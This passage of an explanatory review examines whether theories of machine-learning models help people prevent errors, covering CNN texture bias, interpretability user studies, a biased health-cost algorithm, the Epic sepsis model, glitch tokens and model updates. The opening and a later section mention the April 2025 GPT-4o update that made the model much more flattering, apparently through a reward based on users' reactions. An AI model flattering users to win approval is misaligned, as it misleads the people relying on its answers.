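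None of the new studies tests OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. That account concerns a change between two versions of a product that had both been through SFT, so it is a claim about amplification. The preference training that Yang and colleagues examined used fixed sets of comparisons, while OpenAI's update included a reward based on the reactions of ChatGPT's own users. That reward could have had a large effect even if preference training adds little to a typical small model. The GPT-4o episode is also weak evidence for a general theory, because it was a single update that made several changes at once, with no ablation.

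### Texture or shape?

Many researchers assumed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which recognise images by scanning them with small filters, identified objects by their shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested this on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using pictures in which shape and texture conflicted. When shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, a standard network, ResNet-50, gave a 63.9% probability to Indian elephant and almost no probability to any kind of cat. People usually went by the shape. When trained on versions of the photographs in altered artistic styles, the same kind of network learned to rely on shape instead, so its design did not force it to use texture.

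Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) retested the original claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* and raised three objections to the experiment with conflicting pictures. The "texture" often included colours and recognisable parts of objects. It also covered both the object and the background, so it took up more space than the shape. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

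They also argue that a network's preference between two conflicting cues does not show which cue it needs. In an invented example, texture adds 3 to a network's score for an animal and shape adds 2. The cat with elephant skin scores 3 for elephant and 2 for cat, so the network answers "elephant". An ordinary photograph of a cat scores 5 for cat and 0 for elephant. If someone removes the texture, cat still leads by 2, so the network can recognise a cat without texture even though it follows texture whenever the cues conflict.

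Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. They smoothed away texture with a filter, and disrupted shape by cutting each image into squares and shuffling them. A grid of nine squares broke up the object's outline, while a grid of 36 also broke up its parts. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% with the outline broken up, but only 28% with the parts broken up as well. In that last condition, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with more modern methods kept 62%.

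The comparison between 80% and 28% is uneven because, by the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the fine shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape might have reduced recognition further. The 28% is still strong evidence against the simplest version of the original theory, because the shuffled squares kept all their texture and the network could no longer recognise most of the objects, though the false edges between the squares may have caused some of the errors.

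The original test could not distinguish texture from small pieces of shape, such as an ear or a patch of outline, because its pictures changed both together. The standard ResNet-50 depends on local detail far more than people do, and it classifies by the elephant skin when the cues conflict. But it was a mistake to conclude that it needs texture to recognise objects. The theory also applied more narrowly than many readers assumed. When Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests in other fields, models for medical images depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

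## Do people who rely on a theory make fewer errors?

A correct theory of a model can still fail to prevent errors. Readers have to understand it, use it to predict what the model will do, and then make better decisions. They can succeed at one of these without the others. For example, a nurse might know that a summarising tool omits allergies mentioned outside the "Allergies" section, but fail to recognise such a note on a busy ward. Or she might recognise it but have no time to read the original.

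In the experiments below, people often overestimated how well they understood a model, and accurate warnings about its failures improved some decisions but not others. None of them gave participants a full theory that included a cause. The best evidence that a cause matters comes from two medical systems that hospitals used on real patients.

### Do people understand what they are shown?

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had a readable model of the type Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. The other five had a more opaque model with SHAP explanations.

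The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as people sometimes do to fill in missing values. The model therefore predicted unusually high incomes at exactly 38. Only four of the eleven participants noticed anything wrong. One who saw the spike commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense. Only one person questioned a column that listed federal employees under three different names.

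On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. These results show that people's confidence is a poor measure of whether they have understood an explanation. The study had no group without the tools, so it doesn't show whether the tools helped or harmed.

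Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning and gave about half of them nonsensical explanations, made by rearranging the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important, and the reverse. Participants who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but their ratings of whether it was ready for deployment were not detectably lower. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated its readiness favourably. Many said they relied on intuition or on the accuracy figures, and some treated the existence of a clear chart as a reason for trust.

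Participants with the readable model correctly answered more questions about the charts than those with SHAP, and reported less mental effort. This somewhat supports Rudin's preference for readable models, though the two tools also drew their charts differently.

People can also use a tool without fully understanding it. Most of the ten practitioners interviewed for *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) could answer questions with an explanation tool but struggled with the statistical ideas behind it. This is another reason to test readers on new cases instead of only asking them to explain a theory.

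### Can people predict where a model will fail?

Developers often look for a model's weaknesses by reading its mistakes. Slice discovery algorithms try to make this easier by finding groups of similar cases, called slices, on which the model makes many errors. A person then describes what the cases in each slice have in common.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these descriptions are right. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. For each group, they described a kind of photograph they expected the model to do badly on. Some groups came from two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random collections of the model's mistakes.

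The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these photographs than on photographs of the same object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
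| Random mistakes | 35% |
| Groups from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Groups from Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. That advantage was large, but about a quarter of the descriptions were still wrong, and a team that acted on a wrong one could waste months collecting data the model didn't need.

Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two algorithms' groups, so a good fit didn't make a description more likely to be correct. Suppose, for example, that a model misses 30% of all giraffes and also 30% of giraffes behind trees, so trees make no difference. It would fail on about 60 of 200 photographs of giraffes behind trees. An algorithm that looks for similar mistakes could put 20 of those 60 on one page, and anyone who saw the page would think the trees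 caused the mistakes. The remedy is to also check photographs of giraffes behind trees that the algorithm didn't select.

The students also disagreed about what they saw. Three of them described each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the algorithms' groups. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. Publishing a collection of errors therefore doesn't give readers a shared theory.

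Most chatbot users try a few questions and guess from the answers what else the chatbot can do, without an organised collection of its mistakes to consult. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these guesses in an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, arithmetic and moral reasoning.

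For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, they could be badly wrong. For example, people who saw a model work out which position a football player had ended up in became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly. A person who could answer the first question would almost certainly have answered the second, but the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model, got only the first right.

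Vafa and colleagues show that a better model can produce more errors in use if its user overestimates what it can do. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic, and its user knows this and asks it nothing else. That user gets no wrong answers. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus, so it is at least as good as the first on every question. If its user assumes it can do all mathematics and asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

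To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored people's beliefs with the formula

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the probability the user assigns to the model being correct, and α sets how much it matters to avoid a wrong answer. A user with α = 1 relies on the model whenever b is above 50%, and a user with α = 99 does so only when b is above 99%. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

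GPT-4 scored highest of eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) but lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392 at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that capable models can give cautious users false confidence. This is plausible because good answers raise expectations even for questions the model will get wrong.

The difference between the models is tiny, however. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.379 means people gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, and 0.392 means they gave Alpaca about 61%. A small language model trained on the survey estimated these beliefs. It is safer to conclude that people expected too much of all eight models on the questions the models got wrong.

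The eight models are also old, and newer ones answer far more of these questions correctly. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people still overestimated the accuracy of answers from later models, including GPT-4o. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Neither study gave users a theory of the model, so we don't know how much one would have improved their predictions.

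### Do warnings improve decisions?

Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested whether people make better decisions when they know where an AI fails (*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, 2023). They recruited 225 people online for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Each person judged 30 items, either alone, with an AI's suggested answers, or with the suggestions and short warnings. A warning might be that the AI was only 20% accurate on reviews of this type.

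The AI was simulated. Its suggestions were right for 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 items in one difficult group and 1 of 5 in another. The warnings appeared only on items in the difficult groups and were true by design.

People with the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people working alone by about 14 percentage points on reviews (95% interval 6 to 22) and about 8 points on birds (0 to 16). The two groups did not differ significantly on satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. The effect of the warnings themselves is the difference in overall accuracy between people who had the AI with warnings and people who had the AI without them. That difference was not significant in any of the three tasks, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

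The warning helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. On these birds, people who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse than people working alone. People who also saw the warning did better than those who saw only the suggestions, so the warning prevented errors that the AI would otherwise have caused.

On the reviews, the warnings had no detectable effect on the items they described. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right on 22 of the 30 items, or 73%, and the participants averaged less than that. Since each review was either real or fake, someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared would have been right on 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 items, or 87%, without reading any reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it. A warning with an instruction to choose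 the opposite answer might have worked much better.

The effect may also grow with practice. In the reviews task, the accuracy of people with warnings rose by about 0.6 percentage points per item, or about 18 points over the session. This result was exploratory, and participants were paid the same however well they did. Their ratings of the AI's helpfulness and trustworthiness did not differ significantly between those who saw warnings and those who didn't, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the benefit for the woodpeckers.

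In the experiment, the warning appeared on exactly the items it applied to. This made it easier to use than a public theory, whose readers usually have to recognise those cases themselves. A hospital could remove this difficulty by building the theory into its software, for example by flagging every note that mentions an allergy outside the usual section.

Cabrera and colleagues described what the AI got wrong but not why. To measure how much knowing the cause helps, researchers could give one group a list of known failures and another group the same list with the cause of the failures, then test both groups on a kind of failure that wasn't on the list. If knowing the cause helps, the second group should make fewer errors on this test.

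### Misplaced reliance

A persuasive but wrong theory can do more harm than no theory, because it gives people a reason to stop checking. The woodpecker result shows that people may follow an AI even when they would do better alone. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) cites a study in which users of medical decision software relied too much on its recommendations and too little on their own expertise. It also describes research suggesting that seeing how a model works can make people worse at correcting its mistakes, an effect that Kaur and colleagues attribute to information overload.

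The harm depends on whether the theory is a warning to distrust the model or a reassurance that people can rely on it. In an invented example, hospital staff working alone get 80% of a certain type of case right. The AI gets 95% right if it handles that type well and 20% if it doesn't. The table shows how the staff's accuracy changes, in percentage points, if they follow the theory instead of doing what they would otherwise have done. They would have followed the AI without a warning and worked alone without reassurance.

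| What the theory says | If it is right | If it is wrong | How often it must be right to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore the AI on these cases" | +60 | −15 | more than 20% |
| "Follow the AI on these cases" | +15 | −60 | more than 80% |

With these numbers, a warning that is right only half the time is worth following, but reassurance that is right 73% of the time does harm. A description from a student who had used Domino would be good enough for a warning. In practice, warnings also take time, and people start to ignore them if they see too many. Still, authors should demand much stronger evidence for claiming that a model is safe on some kind of case than for claiming that it is unsafe.

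Readers may not demand that evidence. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Sensible AI* that people who have a plausible explanation are not inclined to look for a more accurate one. They base this idea on a theory of how people make sense of events in organisations. They did not test it, but it fits the behaviour of the data scientists who accepted the spike at 38. One of their suggestions is to show people similar cases in which the model gave different outputs. A doctor who sees two nearly identical patients with very different risk scores has a reason to question an account that explains only one of the scores.

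Simulated tasks can't show how much any of this matters on a hospital ward. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, argue that researchers mostly test explanation methods on standard datasets, with online workers as users, so we know little about how well the methods work in practice. The two medical systems below affected real patients, but nobody ran an experiment in which some hospitals received the theory and others didn't.

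### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and doctors. These programmes are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had its predictions, the data behind them, its training objective and the patients' later health. Outsiders can rarely get such information for a commercial product.

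Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital's system automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

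The findings so far show only that the algorithm performed poorly. The theory is that it predicted patients' costs, which were a misleading measure of need. Because access to care was unequal, health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The algorithm learned this difference and gave Black patients lower scores than their health justified.

The averages fit this explanation. Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 compared with 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540). The algorithm also predicted costs about equally well for both groups, which counts against the rival theory that the algorithm was less accurate for Black patients, perhaps because it had seen fewer of them.

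The strongest evidence came from changing the label, the outcome that a model learns to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Because the researchers changed the suspected cause, the label, and kept the data, the difference can't come from the choice of patients or the available inputs.

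The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company worked with the researchers to try a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is unusually good support for a theory of a commercial model, because the company found the same fault in its own data and the proposed remedy removed most of it.

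The theory was more useful here than just knowing that the scores were unfair. A developer who knew only that might have collected more data on Black patients or tried to predict cost more accurately. More accurate predictions would have been just as unfair, because the costs themselves reflected unequal access to care. A developer who knew the theory would have seen that the model had to predict something other than cost.

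The theory also applies to other systems. Anyone who uses spending or past treatment as a measure of need can check whether some groups receive less care than others with the same illness. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), by the same team and others, turns this idea into a procedure. An organisation writes down what its algorithm should predict and what it actually predicts, then compares the two for different groups. The playbook draws on work with dozens of organisations, so others have used the theory to look for the same fault. It describes biased algorithms as common in health care.

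In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) drew a broader lesson from the case, arguing that people should diagram the causes behind their data, including unrecorded ones, before they train a model. For example, if access to care affects cost but is missing from the data, a diagram would show where the model could go wrong. This might have revealed the danger before anyone measured the harm, but, as with the asthma rule, only if someone had thought of the relevant cause.

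The 84% reduction was measured on stored records, and the evidence doesn't show how many patients benefited. To count prevented errors, somebody would have to compare which patients received extra help before and after the change, and check whether their health improved.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if they receive antibiotics early. Epic Systems, whose medical-records software many American hospitals use, supplied a model that regularly updates a sepsis score for each patient. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues published a large independent test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

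Across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It therefore missed two-thirds of the cases, and about seven out of eight alerts were false.

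Many of the correct alerts were of little use because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the 843 stays involved a patient who had not received antibiotics promptly. Those 183 stays were one in every 38 of all stays with an alert. A nurse could reasonably have learned to ignore alerts that were usually wrong, but she would then also have ignored the few that could have helped.

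The test showed that the model performed badly at one hospital system, but not why. STAT, a health news outlet, reported later in 2021 that the model's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics. Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so the model could raise a patient's score after the doctor had recognised the danger. Critics also questioned the definition of sepsis Epic had used to train the model. A model trained on a few health systems may also have been a poor fit for the patients and practices of others.

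If the explanation about antibiotic orders is right and the model partly repeats what doctors already suspect, the model should do much worse when researchers count only the scores from before doctors acted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this at the University of Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, the model did about as well as guessing.

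This supports the theory that the model relied on signs of doctors' suspicion, but doesn't show that it relied on antibiotic orders in particular, because other records also change once a doctor suspects sepsis. Patients also usually become easier to identify as they get sicker, so some decline is expected for any model. A more specific test would be to train two versions, one with antibiotic orders among its inputs and one without, and compare their early scores.

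Epic redesigned the model in 2022. According to STAT, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. These changes address all three proposed reasons at once, so a better result would not show which reason was correct.

Kamran and colleagues used records from before the redesign, so their results don't measure how well the new version works. A fair evaluation would run the old and new versions on the same patients and count only the scores from before doctors began to act. If the new version had a higher AUC over the whole stay but did no better than chance on those early scores, the redesign would have failed at the task that matters.

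Even then, the AUC would not show whether patients received better care. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 patients in one hospital's emergency department to two groups to test Epic's sepsis warning. For one group, the system showed the warning to staff and notified a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. So a model that predicts poorly can still be part of a system that speeds up treatment, though the pharmacist may have caused much of the effect.

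Hospitals could prevent some errors once they knew the model performed poorly, even without knowing why. After reading the 2021 study, a hospital could test the model on its own patients, raise the alert threshold or switch the alerts off. Epic needed an explanation to decide which inputs and definitions to change. The explanation also helps hospitals that buy another company's sepsis model, because they can ask whether its inputs include doctors' orders and how well it performs before doctors place those orders.

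## Does a theory still hold for the next version of the model?

When Epic redesigned its sepsis model in 2022, hospitals that knew the old version relied on antibiotic orders could not assume that the new version did too. Developers of language models release new versions every few months, so a theory that took a year to test may describe a model that few people still use, though parts of it may still be true of the next version.

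### What might carry over

A theory of one version may still be right about some or all of the following in the next: the behaviour, its cause in training, the mechanism inside the network, and the mechanism's location. If a hospital retrained one of the Pittsburgh networks on newer records that also left out treatment, the network might still give asthmatic patients low scores for the same reason. But it might now infer asthma from wheezing and age, and do so in a different layer.

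A mechanism's exact location is the part of a theory least likely to hold for the next version of the model. Engineers can swap two attention heads in the same layer, along with their connections, without changing any output, so the heads' numbering is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond. They might do the same job, develop at the same point in training, be at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights.

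Trott tested two of these, timing and depth, on heads that attend to the previous token. The models were four sizes of Pythia, with 14 to 410 million parameters, and nine training runs of each size that differed in their random starting points. The score for each head was

R = average share of attention that the head gives to the token just before the current one

In all four sizes, heads with high scores emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. Their depth varied more. In the smallest model, they formed in the third layer in some runs and in the fourth in others. These are favourable conditions for a theory to carry over, since the heads' job is simple and all the models learned from the same text. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not whether the models relied on them. Even so, the variation in depth is a good reason to treat an instruction such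 as "disable this head" as valid for one set of weights only.

Trott argues that such generalisations would still be needed even if software could analyse every new model automatically, because a theory of what makes two models alike is itself a sign of scientific progress, and researchers with results from thousands of models would still need terms for comparing them. Users have more practical reasons to need them. Most can't run the software because they don't have the weights, and the software finds only the kinds of mechanism it was designed to detect. But if a developer has a reliable automated test, rerunning it is better than arguing about whether the old result still applies.

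### Glitch tokens

The theory of glitch tokens has carried over unusually well to later models. It begins with the tokenizer, a separate program that cuts text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Most tokenizers build this list by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the most common pair of neighbours in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the list, and repeats until the list is full. The intermediate pieces stay in the list, so GPT-2's vocabulary contains both " TheNitrome" (number 42,089) and " TheNitromeFan" (42,090), although the first hardly ever occurs without "Fan".

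In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) grouped the tokens of GPT models by their embeddings and kept finding the same odd strings near the centres of the groups. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one of them, " SolidGoldMagikarp", it output "distribute". An older OpenAI model produced insults in response to some of these requests. Rumbelow and Watkins tried all 50,257 tokens and found 374 that caused problems. They considered about 133 of these truly weird. The rest were mostly word fragments that ChatGPT completed, such as "bsite", which it repeated as "website".

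Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the text used to build the tokenizer had included web text that developers later left out of the model's training data, so the model had hardly learned what these tokens meant. According to the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, readers traced several of the strings to the usernames of people in a Reddit community that counts upwards together. Some had posted tens of thousands of comments containing only a number, and their usernames appeared often enough to become single tokens. A filter for low-quality text would probably have removed their comments from the training data, though this is a plausible guess because OpenAI has not published that data.

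### Testing the theory on other models

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this explanation into a method of detection. In most models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step. If each step shrinks an embedding by 0.01% and nothing else ever changes it, then after 50,000 steps the share of its original size that remains is

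0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.007

Unusually small embeddings are therefore a sign of tokens that the model has rarely or never seen. Some models use the same table to read and to produce tokens, and there the method needs a different sign. Training lowers the probability of every token that doesn't come next, which moves all the unused tokens in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, call the average u, and compute for each token i

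distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between i's vector and u

A small distance suggests that a token is under-trained. The 2% of tokens with the smallest distances are then tested with repetitive prompts that would make the model produce almost any normal token. A token is confirmed as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

OLMo v1.7 allowed a check of the method because its developers had published the training text. The method's signs closely tracked how often each token had appeared in that text. Prompting the model with all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 of them. Prompting it with only the most suspicious 2% confirmed 175, so the shortcut missed 16.

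Models that share a tokenizer provide a further test. If the tokenizer alone causes the problem, they should all have about the same number of faulty tokens. If the cause is a mismatch between the tokenizer's sample and the model's training text, the number should vary with that text.

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed tokens / tokens tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-2's | Phi-2 | 103 / 999 |
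| GPT-2's | GPT-J | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | Pythia 6.7B | 14 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo v1.7 | 178 / 993 |

GPT-NeoX was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer and has very few faulty tokens. OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer but trained the model on different text, and OLMo has almost 18 times as many. This is what the mismatch theory predicts, though other differences between the models could also contribute. A list of one model's faulty tokens may therefore not apply to another model with the same tokenizer. For example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as faulty in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

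A list of faulty tokens becomes obsolete when the tokenizer changes, but researchers can use the theory behind it to make a new list. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many tokens that Land and Bartolo had found in open models with the same tokenizer. The same kind of analysis of GPT-4o's new tokenizer found new faulty tokens, including phrases that seem to come from Chinese advertisements. Some suspected faulty tokens from Claude 2's tokenizer caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, whose tokenizer had apparently changed.

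Searching for unused embeddings by their small size doesn't always work on another version of a model. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so its unused embeddings never shrank, and Land and Bartolo had to use the other indicator. Software that automatically searched that version for small embeddings could have missed the unused ones. Inferring training data from embeddings has the same weakness. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses the weights of OpenAI's open model to argue that GPT-5's training text included phrases from adult websites. A commenter objected that many things affect the size of an embedding and recommended ablations.

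### Glitch tokens in current models

Glitch tokens are still common. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten open models, including Qwen3.8, and classed 12% to 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo's usual figure was 0.1% to 1%, but the difference doesn't mean that the problem has grown, because Tang and colleagues count any token that a model fails to repeat, to spell, or to count the characters of. They found 22,026 such tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, which failed to repeat 11,733 of them. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size. Most of the 22,026 may therefore have some cause other than rarity in training.

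Their repair, GlitchPatch, is also a useful test of what causes the failures. In one of their examples, "Fortawesome" is a single glitch token, and a model given it described a game about building forts instead of an icon library. GlitchPatch keeps the text the same but splits it into several well-learned tokens. This fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average, and 82% of those that had failed at repetition. Since only the tokens changed, the failures must depend on the token and not on what the string means.

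The 85% repair rate makes the cause look simpler than it is, because the software tries up to eight ways of splitting each token and keeps the best. Undoing the last merge alone fixed only 38% to 44% of faulty tokens in the three models where this was tested. The repair also doesn't show why a token was faulty, since any string may be easier for a model to spell in smaller pieces.

Tang and colleagues say that the table of repairs must be rebuilt whenever the tokenizer or the weights change, and that this takes between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors. Qwen3.6-27B has 31,040 glitch tokens and Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451, although their vocabularies are the same size. A provider that hosts the model should rerun the search for each new version instead of generalising from the last one. A customer who can't rerun it can still use the theory, for example by checking product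 codes and usernames that the model has to copy exactly.

Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. These reports are worth following up, but a strange output doesn't show that a rare token caused it. Odd vocabulary entries aren't always rare, either. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes groups of ethically concerning words in a small Qwen model that seem to have appeared too often in its training text.

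### Predicting errors from probability

A theory should last longer if it depends on causes that are less specific to one version of the model. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues start from the problem a language model is trained to solve, which they divide into the training task, the distribution of training text and the model's architecture. Because the model is trained to predict the next token, they expect it to be more accurate when the task it is given, the input and the correct output are all probable in ordinary text. They expect this even when the right answer doesn't depend on probability.

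Simple ciphers are a good test because the decoding rule works equally well on any message. In rot-13, each letter stands for the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "hello" becomes "uryyb". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was improbable. It also did better at rot-13, which is common online, than at rarer shifts.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model is choosing between the right word and a more common wrong one:

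odds of the right word = (strength of the evidence from the cipher) × (its frequency / the wrong word's frequency)

If the evidence favours the right word by 20 to 1 but the wrong word is 50 times as common, the odds of the right word are 20/50 = 0.4, and the model will usually choose the wrong one. A model that works through the message letter by letter might have evidence of 1,000 to 1, which raises the odds to 20. But if the wrong word is 5,000 times as common, the odds fall to 0.2 and the model will usually be wrong again. Better reasoning should therefore make such errors rarer, but the remaining errors should still favour the more common word.

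McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 on a preview of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did far better than earlier models, and the rarity of the task mattered much less. It was still more accurate when the correct output was probable, so the direction of that effect carried over. But anyone who had used GPT-4's error rates to predict o1's would have greatly overestimated them.

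Both models are now old, and their results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a current one. A chatbot that writes and runs a short program to decode the message might show no effect, even if its network still has the same tendency. A new test should therefore record whether the system used a tool, and use tasks hard enough to produce errors. If the model gets every answer right, the test can't show which ones were difficult for it.

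### Changes under an unchanged name

Users at least know that they should recheck a theory when o1 replaces GPT-4, but a company can also change a hosted model without changing its name. When asked to repeat the glitch token " Smartstocks", ChatGPT at first answered "Followers". A couple of weeks later it answered "406", and later still it stopped after the opening quotation mark. Rumbelow and Watkins complained that ChatGPT was changing daily and opaquely. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI seemed to have fixed ChatGPT, but an older model available through another OpenAI page still behaved strangely.

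Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the network, the instructions it was given or a filter. If OpenAI had changed only a filter, the theory was still true of the network but no longer predicted what users saw. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a more serious case because it made the model much more flattering within days, under the same name.

One changed answer isn't good evidence of a changed model. Rumbelow and Watkins got different answers to identical prompts even at a setting that should have removed the randomness. A hospital could instead test its note-summarising model on a sample of notes each month and compare the error rates. The standard error of the difference is

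√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p is the error rate and n the number of notes in each month. If errors rise from 10% to 16% with 400 notes in each sample, the rise is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 10.6. With 50 notes in each, the interval runs from −7 to 19, and the hospital can't tell whether anything has changed. It should also keep some of its test cases private, because a developer can fix published examples without fixing the general fault.

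### When a better model makes decisions worse

An update can make a theory harmful even if the new model is more accurate. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who has learned that she can trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate system that makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts the new system on those patients.

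To test this, the researchers paid online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. The workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%.

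The payments below show how the update affects a player who has learned the original pattern perfectly and keeps relying on it. In the last row, all of Marvin's mistakes have moved to objects that the player trusts him on.

| | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 0% | 3.2 cents |
| Update that only removes mistakes | 80% | 0% | 3.2 cents |
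| Update that moves the mistakes | 65% | 15% | 0.2 cents |

After either update, a person who had no theory and accepted every judgement would earn 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent per round. In the last case, the outdated theory is therefore worse than having no theory.

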